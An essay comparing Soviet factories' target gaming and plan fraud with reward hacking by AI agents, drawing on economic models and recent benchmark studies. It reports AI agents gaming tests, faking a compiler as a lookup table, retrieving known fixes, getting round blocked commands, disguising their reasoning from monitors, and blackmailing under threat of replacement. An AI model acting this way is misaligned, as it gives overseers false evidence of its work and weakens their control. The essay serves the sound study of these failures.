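# Target gaming and ratchet effects, from Soviet enterprises to AI agents

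## How Soviet enterprises and AI agents are given targets

Target gaming means raising a measured result in ways that do little for the purpose behind the measure. In the related ratchet effect, a worker or factory holds back now because good performance would bring a harder target later. Much of what economists know about both comes from the Soviet Union, where from the end of the 1920s the state set output targets for factories and rewarded managers for reaching them. AI agents, language-model systems that carry out long tasks with software tools, also work towards objectives set by others, and researchers have begun to apply the same economics to them. Both settings have an indicator, the quantity used to judge performance (such as tonnes of steel or tests passed), and usually a target, the level that the indicator should reach.

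### From the Politburo to the factory

The Politburo, a committee of about ten Communist Party leaders, headed the Soviet hierarchy. The government cabinet and Gosplan, the state planning commission, ranked below it and above the industrial ministries. Each ministry contained main administrations, or *glavki*, which each ran a branch such as metals or wool. The enterprises were at the bottom, each under a director who answered personally for its results. A director's planner, meaning the authority that set targets and rewards, was in practice the next level up, usually the glavk.

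Soviet leaders set very little of a factory's plan themselves. In September 1936 Lazar Kaganovich, Stalin's deputy, sent Stalin the Politburo's figures for the coming quarter. *Soviet Planning Archives* (Markevich and Gregory, 2003) calls these the most detailed Politburo instructions on record. The letter set industrial output at 19.7 billion rubles, up 17.3 percent from the previous quarter. It also gave a daily figure for loading railway wagons, a ceiling for investment, and quantities of grain, sugar and vodka for the market. It gave no figure for steel as a whole or for any particular steelworks.

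Gosplan, which employed about 700 specialists in the mid-1930s, turned such totals into "control figures", provisional targets for each ministry. The ministry divided its figure among its glavki, and the glavki divided theirs among factories, with bargaining at every step. Directors cited broken equipment and overdue repairs, hoping the glavk would move some of their tonnage to another plant. The glavk could move tonnage between plants, but it still had to meet its own total. Officially, the cabinet approved the annual plan around New Year, but metalworks were often still waiting for "final" output targets in February or March. In 1937 the metals administration did not approve most of its enterprise plans until August and September. In practice, factories worked to quarterly plans, and superiors changed those partway through too. Halfway through the second quarter of 1937, the same administration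 raised one plant's quarterly target by 30 percent.

The sequence was much the same decades later. Kushnirsky's *Soviet Planning* describes the system between 1965 and 1980, drawing on nearly 14 years at a Gosplan research institute. Kushnirsky counts one and a half rounds of planning. Control figures went down to the enterprises, draft plans came back up with the enterprises' amendments, and revised targets went down again, sometimes very different from what the enterprises had proposed.

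Officials at higher levels could check less. Gosplan's experts knew that enterprises wanted low output targets and generous supplies, but according to Kushnirsky they could not tell whether the reported data were true, so they distrusted whatever enterprises suggested. They could redo the calculations using standard norms for the materials needed per unit of output, but in the 1930s those norms were close to guesswork. The head of supply at the ministry of heavy industry described giving one glavk 100 units and another 90, then swapping the amounts the next quarter to see what happened.

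Ministries knew far more, with 1,000 to 8,000 specialists each, but they had reasons to withhold information because they too were responsible for output. Gregory and Harrison (2005), in *Allocation under Dictatorship*, found that ministries withheld information from Gosplan on grounds of national security, and offered Gosplan modest targets while quietly imposing tougher ones on their own factories. Ministries could still be badly wrong about their own plants. The minister of heavy industry was dismayed to learn that enterprises had fulfilled their production plans for years with 40 to 50 percent of the supplies they had requested.

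The director was the one who knew the state of the furnaces and what was in the storeroom. The *Liberman Proposal*, a reform plan from the early 1960s, assumed that enterprises' own calculations were usually far below their true potential.

Stalin's remedy was to keep one fairly small body, Gosplan, with no output of its own to deliver. Gregory and Harrison write that Gosplan's leaders had only to report honestly on the economy, not make it succeed, whereas almost everyone else around Stalin answered for results and had a motive to shade the truth. The idea was sensible but had an obvious gap, since Gosplan got most of its data from the ministries.

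### The bonus at 100 percent

Pay and careers depended on the ratio of performance to plan. A factory director whose monthly output fell one percentage point short of the plan lost a bonus worth 20 to 50 percent of basic salary, and in individual cases up to 200 percent, according to figures that the economist Joseph Berliner published in 1957 and *Forging Success* (Harrison 2010) reports. Berliner's book drew on interviews with Soviet émigrés and described the managers of the 1930s and 1940s (*Factory and Manager in an Era of Reform*), so the percentages apply to that period. Later bonus rules differed.

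Suppose a director earns 1,000 rubles a month and gets a 300-ruble bonus for reaching 100 percent of plan, but no bonus for falling short. Another scheme pays 3 rubles for every percentage point achieved. Both bonuses cost the state 300 rubles when the factory exactly fulfils its plan.

| Plan fulfilment | Monthly pay, threshold bonus | Monthly pay, proportional bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 1,270 |
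| 98% | 1,000 | 1,294 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 1,297 |
| 100% | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| 101% | 1,300 | 1,303 |

Under the proportional scheme, each step of one percentage point is worth 3 rubles. Under the threshold scheme, the step from 99 to 100 percent is worth 300 rubles and every other step in the table is worth nothing, so a director whose plan is 10,000 tonnes earns no bonus for producing 9,900. A director with an even chance of meeting the plan who can raise that chance to 80 percent by dubious means gains 0.3 × 300 = 90 rubles on average by doing so, nearly a tenth of a month's salary. A director who would otherwise be sure to finish at 85 percent gains nothing by reaching 90.

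Real schemes were more complicated than this. Before 1965, Kushnirsky notes, enterprises also received large bonuses for exceeding the plan, which gave them a reason to seek a low target. The rest of the management team shared in the gains, so the director's deputies had their own reasons to help reach the target. Repeated failure could also bring reprimands, reassignment and lasting damage to a career.

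### Principals, agents and commitment

Economists call this kind of relationship a principal-agent problem. The principal gives a job to an agent, whose interests differ at least a little from the principal's. The agent also has private information, which is whatever it knows about its own capacity or conduct that the principal does not. Private information about what the agent is like, such as how much steel a mill could really roll, is called hidden information, and the problem it causes is adverse selection. When the principal can't see what the agent does once it has the job, such as how hard it works, economists call this hidden action, and the resulting problem is moral hazard.

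*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives an example of hidden action in which a mine owner cannot see whether a miner works hard. The find is worth either $2,000 or $500, and hard work raises the chance of the larger one from one in three to two in three. On a fixed wage, the miner gains nothing from effort and shirks, so the owner can expect about $1,000. If the owner instead pays $100 only for a $2,000 find, hard work earns the miner about $33 more on average. If that is worth the effort to the miner, the miner works hard and the owner's expected profit rises to about $1,433. Although the owner still cannot see the effort, paying for a result that partly depends on it is enough here because that result is exactly what the owner cares about, which a planner who pays on tonnage cannot assume.

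Gregory and Harrison describe the Soviet hierarchy as a "nested dictatorship" in which each principal was also the agent of someone higher, up to Stalin. The CIA's *Management of the Soviet Industrial Enterprise* (1956) similarly describes a system in which each level had its own plan and tried to balance pressure from above for maximum output against resistance from below to commitments that looked infeasible.

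Commitment is a principal's ability to bind itself not to use what it learns later. A planner may promise a director that a good year will not lead to a harder target. But after a good year the planner knows what the factory can do and has every reason to break the promise, and a director who foresees this will not believe it. Soviet leaders were badly placed to make such promises because they deliberately avoided being bound by anything. Gregory and Harrison report that searches of the ministry archives have turned up only one finalised annual plan, for light industry in 1939. All the others were "draft" or "preliminary", and virtually any superior could alter them. Stalin regarded this as a strength, saying that "the creation of the plan is only the beginning."

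### How an AI agent comes by its objective

An AI agent's overseer plays the role of the Soviet planner. The overseer is the developer, user or other AI system that sets the agent's objective and judges the results. The objective can reach the agent through a reward during training, an instruction during use, or another AI agent that coordinates the work.

In reinforcement learning, or training by reward, a model attempts a task many times, a program or a second model scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal parameters to make the steps in high-scoring attempts more probable and those in low-scoring attempts less so. Suppose a model makes eight attempts to repair a faulty program, with a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, and two attempts receive the reward. The adjustment makes the steps in those two more likely next time, whether the model repaired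 the fault or got the tests to pass with the fault still there. As with the director's bonus, narrowly missing the target earns nothing, so an attempt that passes 99 tests out of 100 receives 0. Training shapes the model's behaviour directly, without offering it anything or relying on aims it already has. A bonus, by contrast, has to persuade a person who wants money and perhaps a quiet life, and who may decide that the bonus is not worth the trouble.

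That difference affects the Soviet comparison in two ways. First, an AI agent can behave in distorted ways without any self-interest, simply because the algorithm strengthens whatever scores well. Second, a strategy such as doing less this month to get an easier target next month requires that next month's results influence what the agent does now. Soviet directors met this condition because they had careers to think of, but whether an AI agent meets it has to be shown.

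A user might ask an agent to make a web page load in under a second, or to clear fifty support requests by evening. Unlike training, such an instruction doesn't change the agent's parameters. The figure is part of the text the agent processes, and how far the agent goes to meet it depends on tendencies that training has already produced. In this respect the agent is closer to the director, whose character was also formed before the target arrived. However, the agent draws no salary and often has no next plan period.

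The coordinated arrangement looks most like the Soviet one. In *SwarmBench* (2026), an "agent swarm" has one orchestrator, an AI agent that plans the task, creates sub-agents as the work proceeds, gives them different roles and tools, and combines their results. The orchestrator in *E³-Orch* (2026) chooses from a pool of agents using a profile of each agent's capabilities, cost and tools. It sets a milestone, breaks it into subtasks, delegates them, and then decides whether another round is necessary. The orchestrator in *AOrchestra* (2026) can also learn from past experience to improve how it divides the work and allocates capability, with a penalty for cost. Past performance can therefore influence later assignments, as it did under Gosplan, although a sub-agent that exists for only one subtask has no later assignment to protect.

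Developers also train orchestrators by reward, so the routes can combine. Moonshot AI, a Chinese laboratory, trained the orchestrator of its Kimi K2.5 model to create up to 100 sub-agents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) gives the reward as

$$r = r_{\text{perf}} + \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}$$

where the first term scores performance on the task, the second encourages work in parallel and the third encourages finishing it. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ changed on a schedule during training. Moonshot also used a measure based on critical steps, which separates real parallel progress from padded activity. Soviet planners, who had their own difficulties with padded output, would have seen the need for it.

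### Multi-agent systems as principal-agent problems

Rauba and colleagues argue that researchers should analyse such systems directly as principal-agent problems, with the orchestrator, or the human above it, as principal. They first point out that a sub-agent has its own prompt, tools and documents, which the principal does not automatically see. A person would need too long to read everything, and an orchestrator can process only a limited amount of text at once. If the orchestrator did take in every step, there would be little point in delegating. Some information relevant to the task therefore stays with the sub-agent. The model itself is a further source of private information, because nobody can reliably read its intentions from its parameters, and its written reasoning may be hidden from the principal or may misrepresent how it reached its answer.

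Rauba and colleagues' other premise is that the agent's goals can diverge from the principal's. They cite experiments such as one in which models in simulated companies sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked confidential information when they faced replacement or a conflict of goals. Given both premises, they argue, scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, becomes a rational response to imperfect monitoring. Safety researchers use the term "covert subversion" for an agent that already works against its principal in secret, and "deferred subversion" for one that behaves well to win trust it can exploit later. Rauba and colleagues consider both terms unnecessary, since the first is a case of moral hazard and the second a case of adverse selection.

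The premise about information is the stronger of the two. It does not even require bad intentions, because an orchestrator that cannot check a report has a problem whether the sub-agent misled it or made a mistake. One objection is that better technology will let AI systems observe one another fully. The paper seems right to reply that access to a model's internal states would not guarantee a correct reading of its intent, and that monitoring takes resources in any case.

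The premise about goals is weaker. The experiments show that divergence can occur when experimenters build in a threat or a conflict. The paper's reason for expecting a language model to behave like the rational actor of economic theory is that developers explicitly train these systems to optimise objective functions. But a system trained to optimise an objective will not necessarily pursue that objective, or any other, when circumstances change.

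Mechanism design is the branch of economics concerned with writing rules that make agents' self-interest serve the principal. Its remedies are to limit the possible outcomes and to attach payments or penalties to them. Limits are easy enough to apply to AI agents, but it is much less clear what would count as a payment, and Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that the idea of a contract with a language model is poorly defined. Developers can also retrain an agent, which no planner could do with a factory director. They doubt that retraining will suffice, since training rewards have not so far prevented self-preserving behaviour.

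Soviet enterprises responded to their targets in five ways that AI agents might conceivably repeat. They distorted output to suit the indicator, reported output that did not exist (plan fraud), hid capacity, held back to avoid higher targets, and overspent because they expected to be rescued. A 1971 bonus formula was meant to get enterprises to reveal their hidden capacity.

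## Meeting the indicator without serving its purpose

Soviet planners could not list every thickness of sheet steel or size of shoe in a factory's plan, so they added different products together in one unit, such as tonnes, pieces or rubles, and set a target for the total. The factory's director chose the mix of products, and the mix that reached the target most easily was often not what customers needed. Economists call this the problem of success indicators.

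### Tonnes, pieces and rubles

Soviet steel mills whose plans were set in tonnes made their sheet too thick. A tonne of steel rolled to one millimetre covers about 127 square metres, and rolled to two millimetres it covers about 64. The thinner sheet takes more work, but both count as one tonne. The economic historian Alec Nove, who gathered many such cases, noted that a mill risked missing its plan if it accepted orders for thin sheet. Factories made glass and paper too heavy for the same reason. A factory in Tambov that made chemical equipment avoided switching to better models because they weighed less. In 1959 *Pravda* printed a complaint from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that factories made chandeliers heavy because their plans were set in tonnes.

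Targets set by number of pieces pushed factories towards making small things. One shoe factory made 100,000 pairs for young boys when customers needed men's shoes in a range of sizes. Making small shoes allowed it to get more pairs from its leather and earn the bonus.

Measuring output by gross value in rubles let planners add chandeliers to table lamps, but it also counted the materials that a factory bought. If a factory sewed a coat from 20 rubles' worth of cloth and added 10 rubles of work, the coat counted as 30 rubles of output. If the cloth was worth 50 rubles, the same work produced a coat that counted as 60, which brought the factory twice as far towards its target. Khrushchev also complained about furniture makers, who could meet a ruble target most easily by making oversized sofas. The émigré managers whom Berliner interviewed said that before the war, plants that had fallen behind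 switched to products that had a high price but took little work. Transport was measured in tonne-kilometres, and lorries made useless journeys to increase the total.

A unit for measuring output does harm unless every product earns credit in proportion to its worth to the user. Weight, number and cost each differ from that worth in a different way, so changing the unit changed which products earned too much credit. The 1965 reform tried to take account of customers by counting output sold instead of output made. That removed credit for goods nobody would take, but because shortages were constant, a builder would often take thick sheet rather than go without.

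Most of these cases come from Soviet publications and speeches, and the authorities had little reason to invent them. The cases establish that the distortion was real and familiar. But they were written down because somebody found them absurd, so they don't measure how much of Soviet output the distortion spoiled. The economy grew too much in the 1950s and 1960s for all of its output to have been spoiled this way.

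### The nail factory

The most famous example is a nail factory that made many tiny nails when its target was set by number, and a few enormous ones when it was set by weight. The image of a single giant nail comes from a cartoon in the Soviet satirical magazine *Krokodil*, usually dated to 1954. A worker asks who needs such a nail, and the factory official answers that this is a trifle and the main thing is that they have fulfilled the nail plan in one go. Later retellings added a second crane to hold the nail up and an Order of Lenin for the manager.

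The origin of the story about the two targets is less certain. *Newsweek* printed it as fact in 1957, placing the factory in Kuibyshev, on the Volga. In that account, the manager met a quota for the number of nails by making only small ones. When builders ran short of large nails, the authorities set the quota by weight instead, and the manager switched entirely to large ones. The factory never made medium nails because they didn't help meet either quota. The account is unconfirmed. It gives no year or name, and no Soviet record of the factory seems to have turned up. The satirical cartoon of the giant nail came first, so the magazine may have picked up a joke already in circulation, or the cartoonist may have been mocking a real factory. There is better evidence of the same problem with sheet steel.

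### Why effort follows the measure

The general principle is known as Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart formulated in 1975 in the context of British monetary policy. It holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. Tonnage may be a good enough measure of a mill's usefulness until someone's bonus depends on it. Soviet planners used the same production figures to direct enterprises and to judge them, which gave managers a strong incentive to raise the figures even when doing so didn't make the output more useful.

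Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained when a measure will fail and by how much, which Goodhart's law does not. Earlier models of incentive pay had a single task, so a larger bonus led to more work. In the multitask model, the agent divides effort among several tasks, and the principal can measure only some of them. A bonus may raise total effort, but it also draws effort towards the tasks it rewards.

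Take a foreman with ten hours to divide between tonnage, which the planner measures, and matching customers' orders, which the planner does not. Each task produces value equal to the square root of the hours spent on it, so the first hour on either is worth more than the fifth. The foreman cares equally about both and, without a bonus, gives each five hours. Now the planner adds a bonus worth *b* for each unit of tonnage value. With *m* hours on the measured task and *u* on the unmeasured one, the foreman maximises

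$$(1+b)\sqrt{m} + \sqrt{u}, \qquad m + u = 10,$$

which gives a ratio *m*/*u* of (1 + *b*)².

| Bonus *b* | Hours on tonnage | Hours on orders | Measured value | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

As the bonus rises from 0 to 2, the planner's figures improve by 34 percent while the mill's real value falls by 11 percent. The planner sees only the fourth column, so the bonus appears to be working.

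The example understates the benefit of bonuses because it holds total hours fixed, and bonuses also make people work harder. With *b* at 1, the mill would gain if the bonus got the foreman to work more than about 11 hours. With *b* at 2, the threshold is 12.5 hours. Neither figure includes the cost of the extra hours or of the bonus. Whether a strong reward is worthwhile therefore depends on how much effort it adds compared with how much it diverts.

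Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a starker result for a home-remodelling contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not the contractor's attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. An hour's work is equally tiring for the contractor whichever task it goes to. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, then leads the contractor to spend every hour on finishing on time, so the best contract is a fixed wage. This holds even for a contractor who doesn't mind financial risk. The result does require a contractor who will do a reasonable amount of work for a flat wage and divide it as the homeowner asks, which Soviet planners weren't confident their directors would do.

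The model also suggests remedies other than a weaker bonus. One is to measure the neglected task. Commercial building contracts often do reward punctuality, because the buyers can specify and check quality. Another is to divide the work, giving the easily measured tasks to one person on strong incentives and the rest to someone else on weak ones.

### Reward hacking in theory

AI researchers use the term reward hacking when a system scores well on its measure of success by means its designers did not intend. The related term specification gaming covers any case in which a system satisfies an objective as written but not its purpose. Neither requires intent on the system's part. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes how versions of ChatGPT began mentioning goblins excessively. OpenAI had built a reward model, a program that scores outputs during training, to encourage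 a "Nerdy" persona. The reward model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned mischievous creatures, so training made such mentions more frequent, much as output targets set by weight led Soviet factories to make heavier chandeliers.

Joar Skalse and colleagues gave a formal definition of reward hacking in 2022. They distinguish the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants, from the proxy reward, which the system is trained on. The proxy is "unhackable" if a change in behaviour that raises the expected proxy reward never lowers the expected true reward. Tonnage in the foreman's example fails this test, because moving from five hours to eight raises measured value and lowers total value.

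Their main result is that almost every proxy can be hacked. If the system may choose any behaviour, including random mixtures of actions, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all behaviours as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks nothing. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the system does each thing in each situation. If two such sums point in even slightly different directions, some change in behaviour will raise one and lower the other. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a change. If the system has only a finite list of behaviours to choose from, useful unhackable proxies exist.

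Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, go back to Holmstrom and Milgrom and derive reward hacking from the multitask model. They assume that quality has several dimensions, that evaluation covers fewer of them than there are, that the agent responds to evaluation, and that its resources are finite. A number λ between 0 and 1, the "alignment gap", expresses how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, as opposed to the overseer's real aims. If the overseer gives dimension *i* a weight *wᵢ* and the evaluation gives it a reward weight *rᵢ*, the agent acts as though the weight were

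$$\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i \ \text{ if evaluated}, \qquad (1-\lambda)w_i \ \text{ if not.}$$

The agent therefore puts too little effort into whatever the evaluation leaves out. Setting every weight to 1 and λ to one half gives the foreman's split of 8 hours to 2, and setting λ to two thirds gives 9 to 1. The same formula predicts flattery when human raters reward pleasing answers, relative to accurate ones, more than the developer would want, because the model then puts too much effort into pleasing them.

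These four assumptions are mild, and they imply only that some distortion is inevitable, not that it is large. With λ at 0.1 in the same example, the loss is about a seventh of one percent. The size of λ therefore matters a good deal, and one experiment suggests that λ can grow. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, gave OpenAI's o3 model different beliefs about what users and the grader wanted. Rogero reports that o3 followed what it believed the grader wanted, and did so more as training went on.

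Wang and Huang claim, more ambitiously, that as an agent gains tools, the share of quality dimensions that a developer evaluates shrinks towards zero whenever spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. Each tool adds at least one dimension (whether the agent used it correctly), and each pair of tools that interact adds another (whether the agent passed the output of one properly to the other). If every pair interacts, 5 tools give 15 dimensions, 20 give 210 and 100 give 5,050. A developer who can evaluate only two dimensions per tool would cover 67 percent of the dimensions with 5 tools, 19 percent with 20 and 4 percent with 100.

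The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption that a constant share of all pairs of tools interact, however many tools there are. The argument given for this is that combining tools that never interact would be pointless, which rules out only a share of zero. Some pairs, such as a calendar tool and a compiler, may never interact. If each tool interacts with at most five others, 100 tools give at most 350 dimensions, and two evaluations per tool still cover 57 percent of them. The count also treats every dimension alike, although a few may carry most of the value.

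One objection is that an overseer can judge the finished work as a whole, without checking each interaction. Wang and Huang answer that a single overall score is only one dimension of feedback and leaves the rest uncontrolled. This seems wrong, because a single score that matched the overseer's aims exactly would produce no distortion, and the agent in their own model maximises a single weighted sum. The distortion depends on how closely the score follows the value of the work, whether it is one number or several. Their paper has no experiments, but it makes a testable prediction that the same model given more tools will do worse on the qualities nobody evaluates.

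The closest evidence concerns program size rather than the number of tools. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming jobs, from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, but hidden tests combined the same features, as real use would. For a database, a visible test might check joining two tables or grouping rows, and a hidden one would do both in a single query. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests regardless of the job. The gap between visible and hidden pass rates, measured at the 90th percentile of runs, widened by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size.

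That loosely fits the idea that interactions between parts grow faster than tests can cover them, but size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Zhao and colleagues call the gap reward hacking, and one agent did plainly cheat by writing a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a lookup table of test inputs. But a gap is not proof of cheating, because an agent that tried honestly would also show one if the parts it built did not work together.

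### When agents take the shortcut

Evidence about what agents did avoids this difficulty. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran an early and simple test in 2025. It gave a model a task on which the model usually cheated, then added various requests not to cheat.

| Addition to the task | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| A request to keep to the methods that the task's author had in mind | 95% |
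| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| A request not to "reward hack" | 70% |
| A request to avoid shortcuts because the work will help research on Alzheimer's disease | 70% |

Rogero reproduces the figures, which are all multiples of five. This suggests about 20 runs per prompt. A difference of ten points would then be only two runs, so the ranking is weak evidence. None of the requests came close to stopping the behaviour.

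A larger test in August 2026 reached much the same result with newer models. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) asked seven agents to build statistical models that scored as well as possible on a public test set. Each task contained a planted shortcut. In one task, the records came in groups, as if each group were from a single user or device, and the results in each group shared an offset that nothing else in the data could predict. The public test used the same groups as the training data, so an agent could look up each group's offset. A hidden test used new groups, where the lookup was useless. Two AI judges read the record of each run and classed 57.1 percent of runs as reward hacking.

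Half the runs included a rule against exploiting leaks and duplicates of this kind. These runs are better evidence of gaming, because without the rule an agent that maximised the public score was arguably doing what it had been told. The rule cut the hacking rate from 60.2 to 54.0 percent. Most of the improvement came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2 to 37.8 percent. Four of the seven models showed no significant change, and DeepSeek V4 Pro hacked more often with the rule than without it. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it made no difference. In the runs that both judges classed as hacking, six of the seven agents had usually named the shortcut or questioned the method themselves, so ignorance does not explain the hacking.

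Models take shortcuts far less often when the shortcuts are less inviting. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on office-like jobs such as searching logs and speeding up programs. Each job had an honest solution and some shortcuts, such as a file of precomputed answers near the data. In one run, o3 listed the folder, found such a file and copied the answers in two steps, compared with about eight for the honest solution. The share of runs in which a model took a shortcut ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

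DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3 share an architecture and initial training, but DeepSeek trained R1-Zero further with reinforcement learning and V3 mainly on worked examples. V3 exploited shortcuts in only 0.6 percent of runs, and R1-Zero exploited them more often in all four families of task. Because the two models differ in all of their later training, the comparison can't isolate the effect of reward, but the difference is what one would expect if rewarding a model for results also rewards it for taking shortcuts.

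Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, with more data and tighter limits, but left the shortcuts unchanged. The exploit rate rose for every model, from 11.8 to 19.6 percent for o3 and from 0 to 1.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the latter rise is too small to be reliable on its own. The multitask model would predict this, since a shortcut is more attractive when honest work takes more effort. Soviet directors, too, had the most reason to manipulate their product mix when the plan was hard to reach.

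Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who, in 1989, passed students the answers to a statewide test to improve the teacher's own performance rating. Coding agents can often find the answers themselves by searching the web, because many coding tests use real faults that programmers have since repaired in public. In June 2026, Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reported an audit by Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. An auditing agent read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on one such test, SWE-bench Pro, without knowing which runs had passed. It judged that 63 percent of the successful runs had retrieved the known repair instead of working it out. Most of these had found it on the public web, and some had found it in the project's own history files.

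Cursor then removed the history and blocked most internet access. Scores fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent for Opus 4.8 Max and from 74.7 to 54.0 percent for Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one percentage point.

Opus 4.8 Max's score fell much less than one might expect from the audit. Retrieved repairs accounted for about 55 points of its original score, but sealing the environment lowered the score by only 14. The model apparently could have passed most of those tasks without looking anything up, unless it remembered the repairs from training. Looking up an existing repair is also what a sensible programmer would do at work, as Jain more or less concedes, but it ruins a test meant to measure something else. OpenAI also estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, so neither score is a clean measure of skill.

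### Whether more capable models hack more

Findings conflict on whether more capable models cheat more. In Cursor's runs, newer Claude models gained much more from open access than older ones, but GPT models generally showed smaller gaps and no similar increase. Rogero notes that a test built on impossible tasks also found more cheating by more capable models, with Claude models as the exception. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol, released in 2026, cheated more than any other public model it had run on the same set of software tasks. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues found that stronger models had smaller gaps between results on visible and hidden tests.

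The studies conflict partly because they count different things. A weak model fails hidden tests because it can't build the program, so a measure based on hidden tests will make weak models look like cheats. A measure based on finding answers online will show more cheating by models that are good at searching. Capability also seems to have opposing effects, since a stronger model needs shortcuts less often but finds more of them.

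At any given time, training probably matters more than capability for how often a model exploits its tasks. In Thaman's results, Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed nearly the same share of tasks (88.5 and 87.9 percent), but on the standard tasks Opus 4.5 exploited nothing, while o3 exploited something in nearly one run in eight.

### More strategies, and a fuller record

A factory director had a limited number of ways to meet an indicator, and most of them needed metal, leather or other people's cooperation. An agent can try a new approach in seconds, drawing on everything in its training about how graders and file systems work. If one approach is blocked, it may try another. Rogero reports that when Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain commands for reaching GitHub, where programmers publish code and fixes, the team's agents tried to get the same result with other commands. In July 2026 OpenAI's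 models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to cheat on the tests they had been set.

Developers overseeing AI agents, however, have advantages that Gosplan lacked. Gosplan could not have a mill repeat a quarter's production for different customers, but a developer can run an agent's program on fresh data within minutes. In BAITBENCH, this exposed the agents' shortcuts. In the two tasks that involved predicting a quantity, every run that the judges classed as hacking did worse on the hidden data, usually by a wide margin. A developer can also change the agent's environment. When Thaman protected the grading files, restricted what agents could read and checked intermediate steps, exploits fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent of runs, and the share of tasks completed hardly changed. Thaman expects such gains to shrink as models find subtler exploits.

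An overseer can also read a log of what the agent did. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways of detecting reward hacking in programming tasks and found that an AI judge was highly effective in clear cases and that hidden tests added little. A planner who received a tonnage figure had no such record of the decisions behind it. Agents' written reasoning also helps, within limits. Among the models whose reasoning Thaman could read, 72 percent of exploits came with an explicit rationale, usually presented as ordinary efficiency. An overseer who relied on the reasoning alone would have missed the other 28 percent. Including a monitor of that reasoning in the training reward can make things worse. Rogero describes research in which models learned to disguise their reasoning and kept hacking.

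Rerunning the task works only where the overseer can recognise a good result on fresh cases. That is easy for a prediction and fairly easy for a database. It is much harder to tell whether a program will be readable in two years, or whether a report has left out inconvenient findings. On those questions, the overseer of an AI agent is not much better placed than a Soviet planner judging output by tonnage.

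## False reports and targets set too high

When no choice of products would reach the target, a director could also report output that did not exist. Russians called such output *pripiski*, or "add-ons". Reporting it was a crime, because plans had the force of law, and it was hard to do alone. If a mill reported 100 tonnes of steel and delivered 70, the buyer would soon notice the missing 30 tonnes, so the director needed the buyer to keep quiet.

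Western scholars first learned about plan fraud from émigrés and the Soviet press. The émigrés said that small falsifications were routine but large ones were rare because they were dangerous. "Everyone is checking up all the time," a former ministry official told interviewers. Court and party records from the Soviet archives, which scholars could not see at the time, document many large falsifications.

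### Two sets of cases

Harrison assembled two sets of cases from those records. The first came from a crackdown on plan fraud. In July 1946 a secret government decree ordered prosecutors to stop treating it leniently, and the courts held 160 trials between October 1946 and June 1947. The Soviet republics' justice ministries sent Moscow summaries of 59 of them. The smaller republics summarised about three quarters of their trials, but Russia summarised only a quarter of its 121, and officials there probably picked the more serious or complicated ones.

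The second set comes from the party control commission, which investigated misconduct by Communist Party members, a group that included most managers. Its files for 1943 to 1962 hold 101 complaints of plan fraud, of which investigators upheld 88 and rejected 13. Nobody knows how the commission chose these from the thousands of petitions it received each year, but serious cases were probably more likely to be chosen here too.

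| | Trials, 1946–47 | Party investigations, 1943–62 |
|---|---|---|
| Proven cases | 59 | 88 |
| People accused | 163 | 454 |
| Average number accused per case | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| Most people in one case | 12 | 76 |
| Average fraud, as a share of the plan | 25% (10 cases) | 22% (29 cases) |
| Average loss to the state, in rubles | 124,000 (29 cases) | 1,675,000 (46 cases) |

Frauds of 25 and 22 percent are much too large to be generous rounding, and those in the party files lasted seven to eight months on average. The émigrés seem to have underestimated how much a determined manager could get away with. But few of the files give the fraud as a share of the plan, and serious cases are overrepresented in both sets, so we can't infer from the averages how much a typical factory inflated its figures. Harrison thinks that a great deal of petty fraud never reached the files, and roughly estimates that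 one petty case in a thousand did. That estimate uses the ratio of small to large misconduct from surveys of modern scientists, so it is little more than a guess.

Managers who lied typically claimed to have only just met the plan. In the 16 party cases that record the false figure, every claim was at least 100 percent of the plan and the median was 100.9 percent, as one would expect when the bonus starts at 100 percent.

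### Four ways to cover a shortfall

Harrison sorts the party cases by how the manager covered the gap between output and plan. In self-insurance, the manager drew on hidden reserves. A cotton farm in Uzbekistan, for example, planted land it had not declared, which made its yield look higher than it was. Managers needed no outside help to do this, which may be why the files hold only five such cases. All five were discovered because the manager was also breaking other rules and an insider complained.

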